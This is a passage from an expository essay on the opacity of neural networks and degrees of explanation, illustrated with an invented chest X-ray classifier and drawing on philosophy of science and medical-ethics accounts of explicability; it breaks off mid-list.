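# Degrees of explanation for opaque AI systems: what model documentation and partial explanation convey

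## What is opaque about an AI system and what is still known about it

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it works. Its workings may be kept secret, the person may lack the training to understand them, or the system may be too complex for any human to follow. Large neural networks, which power current chatbots and image classifiers, are too complex for anyone to follow in full, including their developers. People still know a good deal about these networks, including their purpose, the data used to train them, how often they make mistakes on a test, and in some cases parts of how they compute. A person can use this knowledge to give a partial explanation, which provides true information about why something happens but leaves out some of the relevant factors.

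Researchers have built many neural networks that classify chest X-rays by whether they show a certain disease. In an invented example, a developer trains such a network on 200,000 X-rays from two hospitals, each labeled "disease" or "no disease", and then tests it on 1,000 other X-rays, of which 100 show the disease. The network flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

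### How a neural network turns an image into an output

A neural network is a long calculation. To a computer an X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, and the network passes these numbers through layers of small computing units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more fixed number (the bias), and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not:

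output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit receives the numbers 0.5 and 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the unit passes on 0.3. Units in the next layer take such results as inputs, and the process repeats until the last layer produces a single score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold the developer chose, the system flags the X-ray.

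The architecture is the plan of this calculation. It specifies how many layers there are, how many units each has, which units feed into which, and what a unit does with its sum. The weights, which are usually taken to include the biases, are the numbers that fill in the plan. Two networks with the same architecture and different weights can produce quite different scores for the same image.

Training sets the weights automatically, through a long series of small corrections. The developer starts from random weights, or from the weights of a network already trained on other images, and runs a batch of labelled X-rays through the network. A formula called the loss then measures how far the scores are from the labels. For an X-ray that shows the disease, a common choice is −ln p, where p is the score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.2 gives 1.61. The training program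 uses calculus to find which direction of slight change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program then repeats the process with the next batch. With batches of 32 images, one pass through 200,000 X-rays corrects the weights 6,250 times, and training usually runs for several passes. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network applies the same arithmetic to each new X-ray.

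Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an older kind of program. It evaluated board positions up to 12 moves ahead by rules that its designers had written out. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the journalist Oliver Whang's remark that there was "no mystery" about what went on inside such computers. By contrast, the philosopher Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that the developers of a neural network choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the weights, and so do not wholly determine how the network solves the problem. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this work to gardening in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), saying that a person can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.

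### Why reading the weights is not enough

Suppose the classifier flags a patient's X-ray, and the developer opens the file of weights to find out why. The developer can read every weight and repeat every multiplication to get the same score. But the result is a record of millions of steps, none of which is a readable reason such as "a shadow in the left lung suggested disease."

The weights are hard to understand partly because no one can hold millions of quantities in mind at once, and partly because they interact. If the second input of the unit described above rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the sum falls to −0.1 and the unit passes on zero. A slight change in the first input then makes no difference, although its weight is still 2. The same weight can therefore matter for one image and not for another, and the effect of a weight deeper in the network also depends on many other weights.

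The weights also may not be the right thing to look at. Zednik notes that many networks represent abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and that these representations may explain the behaviour better than the weights do. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem in physics. A powerful enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but its owner would have to look for the turbulence or the temperature in a mountain of printout.

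### Opaque to whom, and for what reason

In *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article about spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that classify or rank people and things, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the second is technical illiteracy, and the third comes from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they must run to be useful. A hospital that buys the X-ray classifier could meet all three. The vendor may refuse to hand over the weights. If the vendor does hand them over, the radiologist may not know how to read them. An engineer who can read them still has to make sense of the millions of interacting steps. A contract or a law can end the secrecy, and a course can teach the radiologist to read code, but neither helps the engineer understand those steps.

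The example also shows that a system can be more opaque to one person than to another. The philosopher Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, built this into his definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps and facts that matter for knowing how the output came about. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Zednik applied the definition to machine learning and concluded that no computing system is opaque in itself. He added that the relevant elements vary with the person's role. In his example of a bank's program for rating loan applicants, a teller needs to know what to enter under income and date of birth and which output to pass to the back office. The engineer who maintains the program needs to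 know the variables between input and output.

Read strictly, Humphreys' definition makes opacity very common, because a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one of its relevant elements. He mentioned in a footnote that readers could define partial and full opacity for themselves. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that they should, because a process can become less opaque to someone who studies it and can be less opaque to one person than to another at the same moment. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, likewise place systems on a continuous spectrum, where a system's position depends partly on the observer's background knowledge.

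It is less clear how far study can reduce opacity. San Pedro holds that where a process is essentially opaque, a person's own capacities limit how far its opacity can be reduced. Humphreys tied that limit to the nature of the knower. Zednik treats it as a practical limit that depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools for analysing networks can reduce opacity further. He allows, though, that some systems may stay opaque whatever the tools. If Zednik is right, the statement "nobody knows why the network flagged this X-ray" describes current research and may not stay true.

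### Opaque training and opaque inference

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, also distinguish two kinds of opacity, following the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network has *training opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say how the training data led to its weights, and *inference opacity* when they cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. Hatherley and colleagues attribute training opacity to the sensitivity of learning algorithms to small changes in the data, even in its order, and inference opacity to the network having more weights than human short-term memory can hold.

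A system can have either kind of opacity without the other. A network with only two weights would be easy to follow from input to output, but each weight would be the product of thousands of corrections made in a particular order. If a program instead produced a million simple rules by counting cases, anyone could check where a given rule came from, but the full list would be too long to take in.

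An experiment with chest X-rays gives an idea of how much the order of the training data can matter. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, rebuilt a well-known network called CheXNet 50 times from a collection of 112,120 X-rays. Every run had the same architecture, starting weights, data and settings, and only the order of the training images changed. The 50 networks were close in overall accuracy. For pneumonia, a network had on average a 0.760 chance of scoring a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it, and for 48 of the 50 networks this chance fell within a range of 0.023.

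Predictions for single X-rays were much less stable. Zech and colleagues ranked each prediction among all the predictions for the same finding, and on average an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart. One X-ray ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile for pneumonia across runs. Ranks make the differences look larger than they are in absolute terms, since the average predicted probability of pneumonia was only 1.2 per cent. Still, the highest probability an X-ray received for pneumonia was typically more than six times the lowest.

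So a developer can know every training image and setting and still be unable to predict which patients the finished network will rank as high-risk. Averaging the predictions of ten networks reduced the relative variation by nearly 70 per cent, which makes the output steadier but no easier to explain. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), researchers retrained four newer chest X-ray models under different random seeds, and overall scores also held fairly steady, with a standard deviation of at most 0.014. That check compared overall scores, and the CheXNet result is a reason not to infer from them that the predictions for individual patients held steady too.

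### What developers withhold and what nobody knows

When a company does not explain an output, an outsider can easily misjudge whether the company is withholding the explanation or does not have one. The vendor of the X-ray classifier could publish the names of the two hospitals, but it could not publish the reason the network flagged a particular X-ray, because it does not know the reason. Releasing the weights would not reveal it either. SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?* says, in a comment on a House of Lords report, that publishing a model's parameters does not demystify its decisions.

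According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the computations inside trained networks, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so secrecy was not what made these models opaque. Developers with full access to their own models are still working on the problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every frontier laboratory now has a team whose task is to find out what its own AI is doing.

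There is, however, a large body of ordinary facts that a developer does know. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word "interpretability" for questions about how a model functions or how it came to a specific output. Questions about how people designed, tested and govern the system he calls questions of transparency, and a developer can answer many of those about an opaque network. For the X-ray classifier the answers would include:

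- its purpose, which is to flag chest X-rays that may show one disease;
- its architecture, down to the last unit and connection;
- the sources of its data, here 200,000 labelled X-rays from two hospitals;
- the training procedure, including the loss, the step size, the number of passes and the starting weights;
- the test results, here the counts of correct and wrong flags on 1,000 other X-rays.

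Hatherley and colleagues observe that information about an AI system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output, even when the doctor cannot see the reasoning behind it. *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (Ursin, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four levels of explicability for doctors who must inform patients, from disclosing that AI is in use to explaining its results.

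The developer's knowledge also has more ordinary gaps. The developer knows that the 200,000 X-rays came from two hospitals but has not looked at all of them, and some of the labels may be wrong without anyone having noticed. The developer also doesn't know how often the classifier would err at a third hospital, because no one has measured it. Measuring it requires testing the classifier on labelled X-rays from that hospital, but doesn't require understanding the weights.

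## How an explanation can be partial, and when more detail makes it better

Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about whether incomplete information, like what a developer knows about an opaque network, explains anything. Those who think it does have also tried to work out how much it explains, and why some true details improve an explanation while others make it worse.

### Explanation as derivation and as information about causes

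Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the subject in the middle of the twentieth century, held that to explain an event is to derive it. A full explanation in his sense is an argument whose premises are true laws and particular facts, and whose conclusion is that the event took place. Hempel knew that historians almost never produce such arguments. He said they usually offer an explanation sketch, a rough indication of the relevant laws and facts that further research would have to fill in. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* quotes Hempel's comparison of an incomplete causal statement to "a note saying that there is a treasure hidden somewhere". Such a statement can help someone who investigates further, but it is not itself a full explanation.

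By this standard, the unreadable record of a network's multiplications comes close to a full explanation of a score, because the weights, the image and the rules of arithmetic together entail the score. Lewis explains why such a derivation can still be unhelpful. It presents one cross-section of the causes, and it can include a lot that the listener takes for granted while omitting the part the listener wants to know.

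Lewis argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The causal history is everything the event depended on, directly or through a chain of other events. In his example of a car crash, it includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the driver's upbringing, the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could list it all, so every answer to a why-question is partial, and some are more partial than others. Lewis therefore changed Hempel's treasure metaphor to one of coins scattered over the sea floor by a shipwreck, where each coin a diver finds has value by itself and is also a clue to where others lie.

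Peter Railton, a philosopher who started from Hempel's account, reached a similar view. He imagined an *ideal explanatory text* containing all the derivations that lead up to an event, and he counted a statement as explanatory if it tells people something about that text. *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* quotes his example of a gas, where the ideal text is a complete causal history of the gas's state at a given time. For a flagged X-ray, the text would cover the arithmetic of every layer, every correction that training made to every weight, the scanners that took the training images, and the doctors who labelled them. Nobody will ever write such a text, but a true statement about any part of it conveys something, even if the statement is quite abstract or negative. For example, if the network receives only the image, the developer can tell a patient that her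 name played no part in the score.

On this view, very little information is enough for an explanation. Lewis accepts this even for the old joke about the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The answer at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. By the same reasoning, "the network flagged the X-ray because its training led it to" is a true but very weak explanation. Lewis notes that true information can still disappoint if it excludes few possibilities, is already known to the listener, concerns the wrong part of the causal history, or is too disorganized for the listener to take in. He does not offer a way to measure how much of an event a given cause explains.

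### How much of a difference a cause explains

*Degree of explanation* (Northcott, 2013) proposed such a measure. For example, suppose a third hospital tests the X-ray classifier. The network flags 60% of the X-rays that show the disease, compared with 90% in the developer's own test. The third hospital has different scanners, so an engineer runs its X-rays through a program that adjusts them to match images from the original scanners. With the same patients and threshold, the same network now flags 80%.

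The explanandum is that the detection rate is 60% rather than 90%. Northcott writes the actual value as Y_A∗ and the contrast as Y_C∗. The proposed explanation also has an actual part and a contrast, here the third hospital's scanners rather than the original ones. Y_A is the value that goes with the actual cause, and Y_C is the value there would have been with the alternative cause and everything else the same. The degree of explanation is then

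|Y_A∗ − Y_A| + |Y_C∗ − Y_C|

and a lower score is better. For the scanners it comes to |60 − 60| + |90 − 80| = 10. A score of zero would be a full explanation. A factor that explains nothing typically scores as much as the whole difference, in this case 30. So the scanners account for 20 of the 30 points, and 10 remain unexplained.

It is less obvious why the second term is needed. In Northcott's example, someone explains why a cup of tea is at 23°C rather than 0°C by saying that their team won last night's game. Given the win, the tea is indeed at 23°C, so the first term is zero. But the tea would also have been at 23°C after a defeat, so the second term is |0 − 23| = 23, and the win does not explain the temperature at all.

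The comparison has to work like a controlled experiment. If the engineer's program also sharpened faint shadows, nobody could tell how much of the 20 points was due to the scanners and how much to the sharpening.

We can conclude that all the other causes together are worth 10 points only if the causes do not interact. Northcott describes a plant that grows 2 inches with one fertiliser, 4 inches with another and 14 inches with both. Without the first fertiliser the plant reaches 4 inches, and without the second it reaches 2, so their scores are 4 and 2 out of a possible 14, and each explains most of the growth. Something similar could happen at the third hospital if its patients had milder disease and its scanners blurred the faint shadows that mild disease produces. Correcting the images might then recover much of the lost detection, and so might testing patients with more advanced disease.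 The shares of the two causes could therefore add up to more than 30 points.

Northcott uses "partial" more narrowly than Lewis. For Lewis, an explanation is partial if it leaves out any of the event's causal history, so all explanations are partial. Northcott thinks this makes the standard for a full explanation unattainable. He calls a cause fully explanatory if it makes all of the difference in question and partly explanatory if it makes only some of it. A cause can be fully explanatory in this sense even if the event has many other causes.

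### How the contrast changes the answer

A why-question often has an unspoken "rather than". Lewis once visited Melbourne, and if someone asked why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, the right answer was that Monash University had invited him. His liking for good friends, cool weather and trains also helped cause the visit, but it would have done the same for a visit to any of the other places. Similarly, the classifier's limited training data is part of the reason it misses anyone at all. But the limited data does not by itself explain why the classifier does worse at the third hospital than in the developer's test, because it had the same training in both cases.

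Northcott's formula lets us calculate the effect of the contrast. The rows below use the same facts about the scanners and differ only in the question.

| Why is the detection rate 60%… | Score if nothing is explained | Score for the scanners |
|---|---|---|
| rather than 90%? | 30 | 10 |
| rather than 80%? | 20 | 0 |
| rather than 100%? | 40 | 20 |
| rather than 50%? | 10 | 30 |

The scanners fully explain why the rate is 60% rather than 80%, and half explain why the network is not perfect at the third hospital. They are a worse explanation than an irrelevant fact for why the rate is as high as 60% rather than 50%, because they pushed the rate down. In Northcott's everyday parallel, air conditioning may be a cause of a room's low temperature without explaining why the room is warmer than last year.

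Changing the contrast can also reverse which of two causes explains more. Northcott asks why the first atomic bombing took place on 6 August 1945, and considers the fine weather that day and Japan's reluctance to surrender. For single events, his formula adds the probability that the event would not have happened given the actual cause to the probability that the contrast would not have happened given the alternative cause. A lower score means that the cause explains more. If the question is why the bombing happened that day rather than a few days later, he gives the weather an illustrative score of 0.1 and Japan's reluctance 0.9, so the weather explains far more. If the question is why it happened in 1945 rather than years later, Japan's reluctance explains more.

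When the same formula is applied to a single X-ray, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, because the trained network always gives the same image the same score. Northcott notes that in such cases a factor explains either everything or nothing. If the network misses a patient's disease but flags the adjusted image, the scanners fully explain why it missed the disease rather than flagging it. If it misses the adjusted image too, they explain none of it. Out of every 100 patients with the disease at the third hospital, the network misses 40. If the adjustment causes no new misses, the scanners fully explain 20 of those misses and explain nothing about the other 20. Although the scanners explain two-thirds of the drop in the detection rate, they explain either all or none of each patient's missed diagnosis.

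### Five other ways in which explanations differ

How much of a difference a cause makes is only one thing a person might want to know about an explanation. In 2010 the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski distinguished five dimensions on which one explanation can be better than another. Northcott calls their survey excellent except that it does not consider how the importance of a cause varies with the contrast. The dimensions carry over to the classifier as follows:

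- Non-sensitivity is how well an explanation survives changes in the background conditions. If the new scanners lower the detection rate for men and women, at every exposure setting and in every ward, the explanation is less sensitive than if they do so only for one ward at one setting.
- Precision is how finely an explanation specifies what it explains. "Unfamiliar scanners lower the detection rate" may explain why the rate fell, but only a measured relation between image quality and detection could explain why it is 60% rather than 65%.
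- Factual accuracy is how close the explanation is to the truth. A short list of rules that gives the same answer as the network for 95 X-rays in 100 is wrong about the other five, and may be wrong about how the network reached the 95. When the thing explained is a model, researchers usually discuss this under the name of fidelity.
- Degree of integration is how well the explanation connects with other knowledge. The scanner explanation fits in with the physics of X-ray imaging, so a radiologist can use it to guess which other machines will cause trouble. A bare finding that the network does worse on Tuesdays connects with nothing.
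- Cognitive salience is how easily a person can follow and use the explanation. Knowles and Saatsi, in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, gloss it as being easier to grasp and reason with.

These dimensions are partly independent, and they often conflict. The full record of the network's arithmetic explains a score as accurately and precisely as possible, but is almost useless for human reasoning. A heat map that colours the part of the image that mattered most is easy to take in, but may be inaccurate. *Explanatory Power* (Saatsi, 2022) helps sort such conflicts by separating how an explanation relates to the world from how it relates to the people who use it to understand something. Factual accuracy concerns the first relation, and cognitive salience the second. Giving up accuracy for salience trades one kind of merit for another, and no single number can show whether the trade was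 justified. This is a reason for caution about the numerical measures of completeness that researchers have proposed for explanations of neural networks.

On Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's account, all five dimensions matter because they affect which "what if things had been different?" questions a person can answer. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding itself as this ability, which comes in degrees. One computer owner knows the software, another knows the hardware, and most know only how to use it, but all of them understand something about it. He suggests asking exactly what each of them understands. It is better to check this with questions than to rely on a person's own sense of understanding, since people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things.

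### Depth as the range over which a relation holds

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from the same what-if questions and use them to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. In their view an explanation states the values of some variables and a general relation that connects them to the outcome. One of their examples is a relation between the height of a plant and the water and fertiliser it receives:

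height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + unknown influences

A formula relating a particular plant's height to its water and fertiliser need not be a law of nature. It explains something if it correctly predicts how the height would change if someone intervened on the water or the fertiliser, at least within some range. The relation is then *invariant* over that range, and a relation with a wider range gives a deeper explanation. A theory of the plant's physiology should still hold after a flood or a drought, when the simple formula would fail.

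An explanation is deeper in this sense if it correctly predicts what the system in question would do under more kinds of change. A rule about one classifier does not become deeper because it also happens to hold for a hundred others.

Hitchcock and Woodward consider turning a background condition into a variable to be perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen a relation. Galileo's law relates how long an object takes to fall to how far it falls. It works near the surface of the Earth but would give the wrong time on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they hold in both places. Similarly, a rule that relates the classifier's detection rate to image brightness treats the training data as fixed. A deeper rule would include the training data as a variable, and would also predict what the detection rate would have been if the developer had trained the network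 on X-rays from ten hospitals with a variety of scanners.

In Hitchcock and Woodward's view, a relation that is right only at scattered points explains nothing, however many points there are. They compare it to a broken watch that gives the right time twice a day. For example, a formula could exactly match the measured detection rate at every hospital that has tested the classifier, yet be very wrong for a scanner whose images lie between those of two tested scanners.

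Deeper explanations can also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, simple rules drawn directly from the data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. A table of detection rates for the three hospitals may predict next month's results there better than any general theory of how networks respond to unfamiliar images, but it may be no help in predicting results at a fourth hospital.

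Depth is separate from Northcott's degree of explanation, which concerns a single case. The engineer's experiment fully explains why the detection rate is 60% rather than 80%, since the scanners account for the whole difference. But the explanation is very shallow, because the experiment does not show which features of the images lower the rate. The engineer therefore cannot predict what would happen if the hospital changed the exposure time.

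### When more detail makes an explanation better

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives some support to the idea that, if a deeper explanation includes more variables, every added detail is an improvement. Craver discusses explanations that describe a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they work together to produce its behaviour. He places them on a scale from a *mechanism sketch*, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description, which includes every part, activity and feature of the organisation that is relevant to any aspect of the behaviour.

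Gaps in a sketch do little harm if its author marks them, but they do more harm if a word hides them. Craver's examples of such filler terms include "encode", "process" and "represent", which are all common in descriptions of neural networks. A reader told that "the middle layers process the shape of the lungs" cannot tell whether this is shorthand for a known calculation or means only that something happens in those layers and nobody knows what.

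A detailed explanation can still describe the wrong mechanism. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, and a *how-actually* model describes the parts that do produce it. Between them are models that are more or less plausible. A person can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but a thorough account of the sticks would not explain how most people multiply. Similarly, a researcher could work out a detailed procedure for finding the disease that agrees with the classifier on every test image, but the network might use a different procedure. Adding steps to the researcher's procedure would not make it a more accurate description of the network.

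Critics have read accounts like Craver's as implying that more detail is always better, and have pointed out that scientists routinely leave out details. Craver rejects the implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points to his earlier statements that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that explainers have legitimate practical reasons to omit things. He and David Kaplan later replied more fully that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. They call a description complete for a given contrast if it includes all and only the factors relevant to that contrast.

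This kind of completeness is much easier to attain. The number of layers in the classifier affects every score, but it is the same for the original and the adjusted images, so an answer to why the network misses the one and flags the other can leave it out. In the conference talk *mechanistic explanatory texts*, Kohar adds that people can construct such an explanatory text from an incomplete description of the mechanism. So a developer who understands a small part of a network may be able to answer some questions about it completely.

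The reply leaves open how far down the relevant details go. Changing the image's brightness also changes the sums that thousands of units compute and the voltages on the chip that runs them, and all of these changes affect the output. An engineer who stops at brightness therefore needs a reason other than relevance, and the obvious candidates are the listener's purpose and how much the listener can take in.

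Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues for a different solution, on which more information is always better but leaving out a detail sometimes gives more information. He divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, an if-then statement that connects the base to the outcome. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and would have been just as annoyed by anyone else's cough. The base should mention Bob, because "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". The link should leave him out, because "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers every member of the audience and so is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", which it entails.

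An engineer could follow the same advice. In the base, the engineer would state that the X-ray came from scanner 4 at the third hospital and give its exact brightness. In the link, the engineer would state that the network misses the disease in any X-ray below a certain brightness, without mentioning scanner 4. A doctor would then learn what happened to this patient and what to expect from other scanners.

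Bradley does not extend this defence to terms that define a thing by its effects. "Poison kills" is less informative than "cyanide kills" if "poison" just means whatever does that sort of harm. Saying that the network flagged an X-ray because it found "signs of disease" has the same weakness if a sign of disease is whatever makes the network flag an X-ray. Bradley's point matches Craver's warning about filler terms, which also name a role without saying what fills it.

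The argument has two limits when applied to neural networks. First, a broader link has more ways to be false, and Bradley grants that being informative is no reason to believe a statement, so the engineer who drops scanner 4 from the link needs evidence about other scanners. Second, the argument works best for links without exceptions, and most of what people know about a network's behaviour is statistical. A network that misses most dark X-rays may not miss most of those from scanner 4, so removing the detail in this case does not automatically add information.

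### Whether a description explains anything

Much of what a developer knows about a classifier is descriptive, and an old objection is that description, however detailed, is not explanation. Craver supports this objection with several examples. A barometer lets people predict sunny weather but does not explain it. Ptolemy's system of circles predicted where the planets would appear but did not explain why they move. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in a squid's nerve fibre. They could derive many of the signal's features from these equations, but they insisted that the equations did not explain it. By the same standard, the figures of 90% in the developer's test and 60% at the third hospital describe what the classifier does but do not explain why.

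Craver argues that the difference is more than a matter of words. He says explanations are more useful because they let people predict when a familiar pattern will break down. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick from the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap on top did nothing, the chimpanzees kept inserting the stick from the far end. They had apparently learned a rule that worked without learning what the trap did. A hospital that knows only the two detection rates is in a similar position when it buys a new scanner.

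Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, agree that explanation requires information about causes, but they hold that the same statement can be a description in one context and an explanation in another. "I took a walk in the park today" is normally a description, but it becomes an explanation when someone has asked why the speaker's shoes are muddy. A statement is an explanation if it helps to answer a question about causes, and this depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do.

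They make this precise with a model of a conversation. The listener considers several causal stories possible and gives each a probability. On hearing "because X", the listener drops the stories in which X was not a cause, and then chooses an action. The explanation is good to the extent that it improves the choice:

goodness = expected reward with the explanation − expected reward without it

Suppose the third hospital can buy the program that adjusts its images. Buying it gains 10 if the scanners caused the drop in detection and loses 12 if they did not, and the hospital thinks the two equally likely. The expected value of buying is 5 − 6 = −1, so the hospital does not buy and gets 0. If the engineer then explains that the scanners caused the drop, the hospital buys and gets 10, so the goodness of the explanation is 10. If the engineer had instead said that the drop occurred because the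 network gave many diseased X-rays low scores, this would have been true and would even have named a cause. But the hospital still would not have bought the program, so the explanation's goodness would have been 0.

A speaker often does not know what the listener will have to decide. For these cases, Harding and colleagues use a general-purpose test in which the listener picks something to change in order to change the outcome, and scores a point if that change would work. Like Craver, they tie the value of an explanation to control.

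The model also applies to what a speaker leaves out. In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, Alice comes back tanned and explains that she was in Rome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's earlier formal theory would call this a partial explanation, because it omits that the sun was shining. Harding and colleagues reply that the listener can infer the sunshine from her giving Rome as the cause. In another example, Bob arrives late, finds Charlie cross, and wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is also a cause. Alice says, "because you were late", and Bob infers that the birthday was not a cause, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. The same inference can mislead. If a vendor explains the poor results at the third hospital by naming only the scanners, the hospital may conclude that nothing else is wrong and stop looking for the cause of the remaining 10 points.

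The 60% detection rate can be a description or an explanation, depending on the question. It does not explain why the network does worse at the third hospital. If the hospital's doctors begin to rely on the classifier and then overlook more cases than before, the low rate may explain the increase. On this account, how good a statement is also depends on the listener, so news about the scanners could be worth 10 to the hospital and nothing to an engineer who already knows it. But whether the scanners lowered the detection rate does not depend on the listener, and an explanation that gets this wrong can still feel helpful.

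## Explaining the system and explaining a single decision

A request to "explain the AI" can contain several questions. A patient whose X-ray the classifier flagged may want to know whether a computer program was involved at all, how such programs work, how well this one works, or why it flagged her X-ray. The hospital can fully answer one of these questions and tell her very little about the others. Researchers in medical ethics and in law have sorted the questions in two different ways, and European lawmakers and judges have had to decide which questions a company must answer.

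### Four questions for a doctor

Ursin and colleagues ask what a doctor must explain before a patient can give informed consent to a procedure that uses AI. Each of their four levels of explicability answers one question, removes one hurdle to understanding, and comes with a duty for the doctor. They based the hurdles on Burrell's three forms of opacity and a similar list by Ferretti and colleagues.

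| Level | Question | Hurdle | Doctor's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | The patient does not know that AI is involved | Not to deceive the patient |
| 2. Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | The patient does not know how such systems learn and classify | To communicate the general risks of using AI |
| 3. Interpretability | How does this system work? | The patient does not know this system's data, rules and possible outputs | To identify the risks this system poses to individuals and groups |
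| 4. Explainability | Why did the system give this output? | Nobody has given a causal account that links this input to this output | To be ready to defend or challenge the decision |

Other writers use the labels differently. Mittelstadt, for example, uses "interpretability" for both how a system works and why it gave an output, so it is safer to classify an explanation by which of those questions it answers than by its label.

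Even a radiologist may not know that the hospital's image archive includes an AI program. Other doctors may know but not tell patients because they expect them to have irrational fears. Ursin and colleagues reject this reason, since a doctor who presents a finding as purely human work deceives the patient.

A doctor could explain how AI systems generally work by saying that they learn from labelled examples, that the examples may be biased, and that people tend to favour a machine's verdict. Ursin and colleagues think this may be enough if the doctor sees nothing that puts the patient at high risk.

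An explanation of the particular system has to be more specific. Ursin and colleagues cite a 2023 count of 209 radiology AI systems on sale, and ask why a doctor should use one rather than another. A program that recognises 15 diseases will not help a patient with a different disease. A program that learned only from images of white men may do badly on everyone else, and the doctor must find this out and tell the patients it affects. For the X-ray classifier, the doctor would explain that it looks for only one disease, that its training images came from two hospitals, and how often it is wrong.

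Ursin and colleagues consider the fourth question the hardest, because answering it requires ruling out the other possible diagnoses. A doctor uses the answer to justify the next examination or treatment, or to defend a decision to a colleague who disagrees, while a patient may use it to understand her condition and perhaps to change her habits.

Only disclosure is obligatory in every case. How much more the doctor should offer depends partly on the patient's wishes. Patients have a right not to know, but they have to claim it, so the doctor should ask how much they want to know. The doctor should also offer more levels the more invasive and the less reversible a treatment is, and the more it may reduce the patient's quality of life. Ursin and colleagues call for the highest level when a program finds lung cancer on an X-ray and the result points to surgery or chemotherapy, while the lowest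 is enough when a program only estimates a person's age from an X-ray.

By this rule, a doctor could say little about the X-ray classifier if a flag leads only to a second X-ray, but should offer all four levels of explanation if it leads to an operation. Ursin and colleagues also think that detail beyond a certain point is more than duty requires, because time spent on one patient's explanation is taken from other patients. Whether clinicians themselves need a reason for each output is a separate dispute.

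### Information about the model and information about one case

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm*, published in 2017, were interested in people who want to challenge what a machine-learning system has concluded about them. Edwards is a professor of internet law, and Veale was then a doctoral researcher in technology policy. They distinguish *model-centric* explanations, which describe a model as a whole and are the same for everyone, from *subject-centric* explanations, which start from one particular input. They list five kinds of model-centric information. For the X-ray classifier, an example of each would be:

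- Setup information, which covers the model's purpose and type: "This is a neural network that flags chest X-rays that may show one disease."
- Training metadata, which describes the training data and its source: "The network learned from 200,000 X-rays from two hospitals, each with the label 'disease' or 'no disease'."
- Performance metrics, which show how well the model does on new data: "In a test on 1,000 other X-rays, the network flagged 90 of the 100 that showed the disease and wrongly flagged 90 of the 900 healthy ones."
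- Estimated global logics, which summarise how the model generally turns inputs into outputs: "On average, shadows in the lower lungs raise the score more than anything else."
- Process information, which covers how the developer trained the model, tested it and checked it for unwanted properties: "Before release, the developer compared the error rates for men and women."

A developer can write all of this before the patient arrives at the hospital, and published model documentation consists mostly of such statements. The four kinds of subject-centric explanation need her X-ray, or at least an invented one to stand in for it:

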